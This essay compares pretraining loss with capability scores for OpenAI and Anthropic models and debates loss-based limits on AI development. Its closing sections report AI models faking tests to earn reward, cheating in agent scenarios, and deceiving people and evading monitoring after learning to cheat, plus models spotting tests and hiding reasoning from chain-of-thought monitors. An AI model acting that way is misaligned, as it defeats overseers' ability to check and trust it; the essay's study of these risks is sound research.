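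Mowshowitz accepts the story but doubts that it proves much, since everything about the models was improving at the same time. No one predicted which ability would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between losses of 0.68 and 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be.

He also acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically raises capability without lowering the loss. The loss measures how well a model predicts the next token immediately, so it doesn't capture the gains of a model that has learned to think for ten minutes before answering.

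### Ability rose while the loss stood still

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), by METR researchers, fits two straight lines to the 13 released models in OpenAI's chart. In this fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years.

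Even the earlier rate overstates how fast the loss fell in the middle of the period, because much of the fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz observes that the loss barely differed between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025). He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception.

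To see how much progress that was, one needs a measure of ability that works across several years. Single benchmarks don't, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, joined about 40 benchmarks into one scale covering about 200 models. They gave each model a capability c, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope s. In its usual form, the curve that connects them is

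expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model far below that difficulty scores about zero and a model far above it scores about 100%, so only benchmarks with a difficulty near a model's capability help to estimate that capability. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

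On Epoch AI's list, GPT-3.5 has 119 points, the first GPT-4 has 126 and GPT-5.2 has 152. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, pretraining loss fell by 0.08 and the score rose by 7 points. The score then rose by another 26 points by GPT-5.2, while the loss hardly changed.

The timing of recent progress also fits RL. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before, with the faster growth starting in April 2024. It notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on RL. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the leading score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Another Epoch AI study found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of ability.

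The match in dates is loose, since April 2024 is five months before o1-preview, although a break estimated from noisy scores could easily be off by that much. The 6 points a year also can't be taken as the rate of progress without RL, because non-reasoning models had some RL too, and companies put less effort into them once reasoning models did better. A more serious doubt is about the scale itself. Benchmarks tend to consist of questions with checkable answers, the same kind of task that developers use for RLVR, so an index built from them will show RL at its best and give little weight to skills like good writing. Ho and colleagues warn that developers can optimise models for particular benchmarks without making them better in general.

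### Kaplan's comparison

Kaplan put the loss figures beside capability scores for individual models. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, report the same numbers from his article. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the index. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, it uses Epoch AI's method with additional results from Anthropic's internal benchmarks. The last column of this table gives Epoch AI's public scores for comparison:

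| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 to 130, depending on version |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 142 |

Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the informal name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two indexes aren't strictly comparable, but their scores differ by at most about three points on every model here, so Kaplan's pattern doesn't depend on Anthropic's private tests.

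GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. If prediction of code is a fair guide to prediction of other text, better prediction can't explain the gap. The gap is then the combined effect of everything OpenAI did differently after pretraining, including RL and the long chains of thought that RL made useful.

Comparing o1 with o3 comes closer to isolating the effect of more RL, because both models reason at length. o3 scored 6.5 points higher at almost equal pretraining loss. But OpenAI said at o3's launch that it had increased both the training computation and the thinking by another factor of ten, so the amounts of RL and thinking changed together.

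GPT-4.5, by contrast, was a much larger model without RL for reasoning. Before its release, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as the company's last model without a chain of thought. Comparing it with GPT-4o shows roughly the effect of better pretraining alone. The loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. This gain contradicts the idea that pretraining had stopped working, but it was less than half of the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, and insiders had hoped for more. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* cites a report from late 2024 that the model, then known inside OpenAI as Orion, improved on its predecessor far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

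OpenAI never released a version of GPT-4.5 with o3's RL. The closest model is GPT-5.5, a reasoning model with a similar pretraining loss to GPT-4.5's, according to Mowshowitz. *A week of new models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 took first place on a leading public index when it came out in April 2026. A year earlier, GPT-4.5 was well behind o3. RL evidently makes a better base model more capable, as it did with GPT-4o's, though GPT-5.5 also had 14 months of other improvements over GPT-4.5.

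These figures allow a rough estimate for today's base models. Suppose OpenAI gave a base model with a loss of 0.76 only the ordinary fine-tuning that GPT-4o received. If each 0.01 reduction in loss raised the score as much as it did between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the model would score about 178, far above o3. If each reduction raised it only as much as between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the model would score about 140, below o3 and even o1. The public evidence doesn't show which estimate is closer, so we can't tell whether imitation alone has by now caught up with the RL of 2025. OpenAI could answer the question by testing such a model and publishing the score.

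Claude 3.6 Sonnet scores 3 points higher than 3.5 Sonnet on the public index, which is within the margins of error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 7 points higher than 3.6. It was the first Claude that could think at length before answering, and Epoch AI scored it with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking. As with o1, the comparison combines a change in training with a change in how the model works on each question.

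Kaplan concludes that the loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities "but not an upper bound". The table supports him for the years up to 2025. It is also consistent with Pachocki's description of RL as elicitation, because both men agree that capability rose without a change in loss. Tests that give a model many attempts at each problem, like those of Yue and colleagues, could help show whether GPT-4o already had o3's abilities in some hidden form, but neither company has published such a test for these models.

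### Other explanations for the same numbers

Between models of equal loss, developers changed the SFT examples and prompts as well as the RL, and they may have used larger models to help with training. Understanding AI reports a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic trained a large Claude 3.5 Opus and, instead of releasing it, used it to write synthetic data and judge answers for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SemiAnalysis suggested that OpenAI was doing the same with Orion. Neither company has confirmed these claims. If they are right, some of the gain at equal loss came from imitating a model with better pretraining, and the table attributes that gain to the wrong stage.

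Each company measures loss on its own code, so a reader can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. OpenAI's own figures may also be inconsistent with one another. The loss is an average per token, and with GPT-4o OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, with a total loss of 910, but the old tokenizer divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the new one into 950. The old model's loss is then 0.91 per token and the new model's is 0.96. Mowshowitz reports a worry that the chart doesn't correct for the change. An uncorrected change would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It wouldn't affect Kaplan's comparisons among GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, which share a tokenizer.

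Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve, flat and then steep, is a measurement artefact. OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small. An artefact could arise if newer models train on material that more closely resembles OpenAI's code, which would lower their loss on this sample without making them better in general. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely.

A result from Microsoft gives his view some support. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its own base model, MAI-2, on the same code with the same tokenizer, and got 0.819. That is also far below GPT-4's 0.91, so at least part of the fall isn't specific to OpenAI's training data. Microsoft works closely with OpenAI, though, and a test on a different company's code would be more convincing.

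Accounts also differ on when OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again. Mowshowitz dates it to GPT-5.3, while *A week of new models* describes GPT-5.5 as the first model since GPT-4.5 that the company trained from scratch. Both could be right if OpenAI continued pretraining an existing base model for GPT-5.3.

Because of this revival, the lesson of 2023 to 2025 may not hold for 2026. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic shows on the ECI from October 2025. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly at about the same time. If Anthropic's did too, pretraining is a likely contributor to the latest acceleration, as RL was to the earlier one. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI's help with research, which could improve either pretraining or RL.

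### Why the companies published

Pachocki published the figures as part of a proposal to slow AI development. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor what models do. One milestone he suggests is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. He favours loss because he thinks surprising new abilities mainly come from pretraining, and because loss can still measure progress after models have saturated older benchmarks. He expects models to notice more often that they are being tested as loss falls further, which makes the tests less reliable.

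Kaplan replies that a limit on loss would restrain the wrong models. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had raised a similar problem with laws, which in early 2025 largely assumed that bigger pretraining runs were the path to more capable AI. The amount of computation used in training is also an unreliable guide to ability. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, which is far fewer than outsiders had estimated, according to Faisal.

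Developers could also manipulate the loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose 1% of test tokens contain a Z and the model gives each a probability of 10⁻²⁰. That alone adds 0.46 to the average loss, so a model at 0.76 would measure 1.22, worse than GPT-3.5, while remaining just as useful for nearly everything. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would be good, but not as good as other proposals.

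Kaplan also objects that developers who can't improve pretraining would put more effort into RL. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Kaplan proposes combining an index of finished models' capabilities, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. He would also place outside auditors inside the companies. Pachocki also wrote of "other measurements", so the two proposals are closer than the disagreement over loss suggests.

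### Is ability from reinforcement learning riskier?

Kaplan argues against pushing developers towards RL because flawed rewards can directly teach a model to chase its score or pursue aims nobody intended. For example, a program that checks code by running tests also rewards a model for faking the tests. Pretraining doesn't give a model any reward to exploit in this way.

He supports this with Anthropic's automated misalignment scores, in which lower is better. IT之家 lists 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, from the smallest pretrained model to the largest. More pretraining evidently doesn't make models look worse on this test. But all four were also trained with RL, and we can't tell from the scores how much, so they can't show that RL is the more dangerous stage. Kaplan adds that larger models more often recognise a test, which could lower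 their scores without improving their behaviour.

Experiments with cheating provide better evidence about RL. The Chinese commentator 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, connects Kaplan's warning to a November 2025 Anthropic study. In that study, models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during RL went on to deceive people and avoid monitoring in situations their training hadn't covered.

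Cheating isn't an unavoidable result of RL, though. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) describes a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that measured how often AI agents cheated in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 4.1%, and several other companies' models more than 10%. All of these models were trained with heavy RL or learned to imitate models that were, so the quality of the rewards and of the other training seems to matter at least as much as the quantity of RL. Gray Swan warns that even a small rate adds up, because agents have many chances to cheat each day.

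Pretraining can also make models harder to monitor. Kaplan concedes that stronger base models can do more of their reasoning internally, rather than in the chain of thought, where a monitor could read it. He reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was also better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought when asked to. His answer is to strengthen the separate monitoring models as the models they watch grow. This risk weakens the case for treating pretraining as the safe stage, and it resembles the worry behind Pachocki's limits.

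Byrnes prefers imitation for a different reason. He argues that ability a model gains by imitation comes with human ways of behaving. A base model might continue "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat. When the same model can act through tools, that continuation becomes an action with an ordinary human goal. RL reinforces whatever earns the reward, whether or not a person would do it. On this view, the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 deserves more suspicion than the 10-point gain from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, because o3's gain didn't come from matching human text more closely.

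His evidence that this human character survives today's RL is mostly that models' reasoning is still readable and that RL supplies very little of their information. One reader replied that the second point has little bearing on safety, because the goals and dispositions that make a model safe or dangerous might take up few bits, as might a general method of reasoning. The reader added that human text includes the notebooks of cruel people and stories about minds written to be alien, which RL could combine and exaggerate. Byrnes thought this a reasonable view of alignment and accepted that he couldn't calculate from first principles how fast RL would wear away what imitation had taught.

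Anthropic's cheating study bears on their disagreement. The researchers repeated the RL with a prompt telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Since the reward was the same, it can't have caused the deception by itself. A likely explanation is that pretraining had linked forbidden cheating with other kinds of dishonesty, and that RL strengthened the whole association. If so, the model learned both the good and the bad character through imitation, and RL selected between them.
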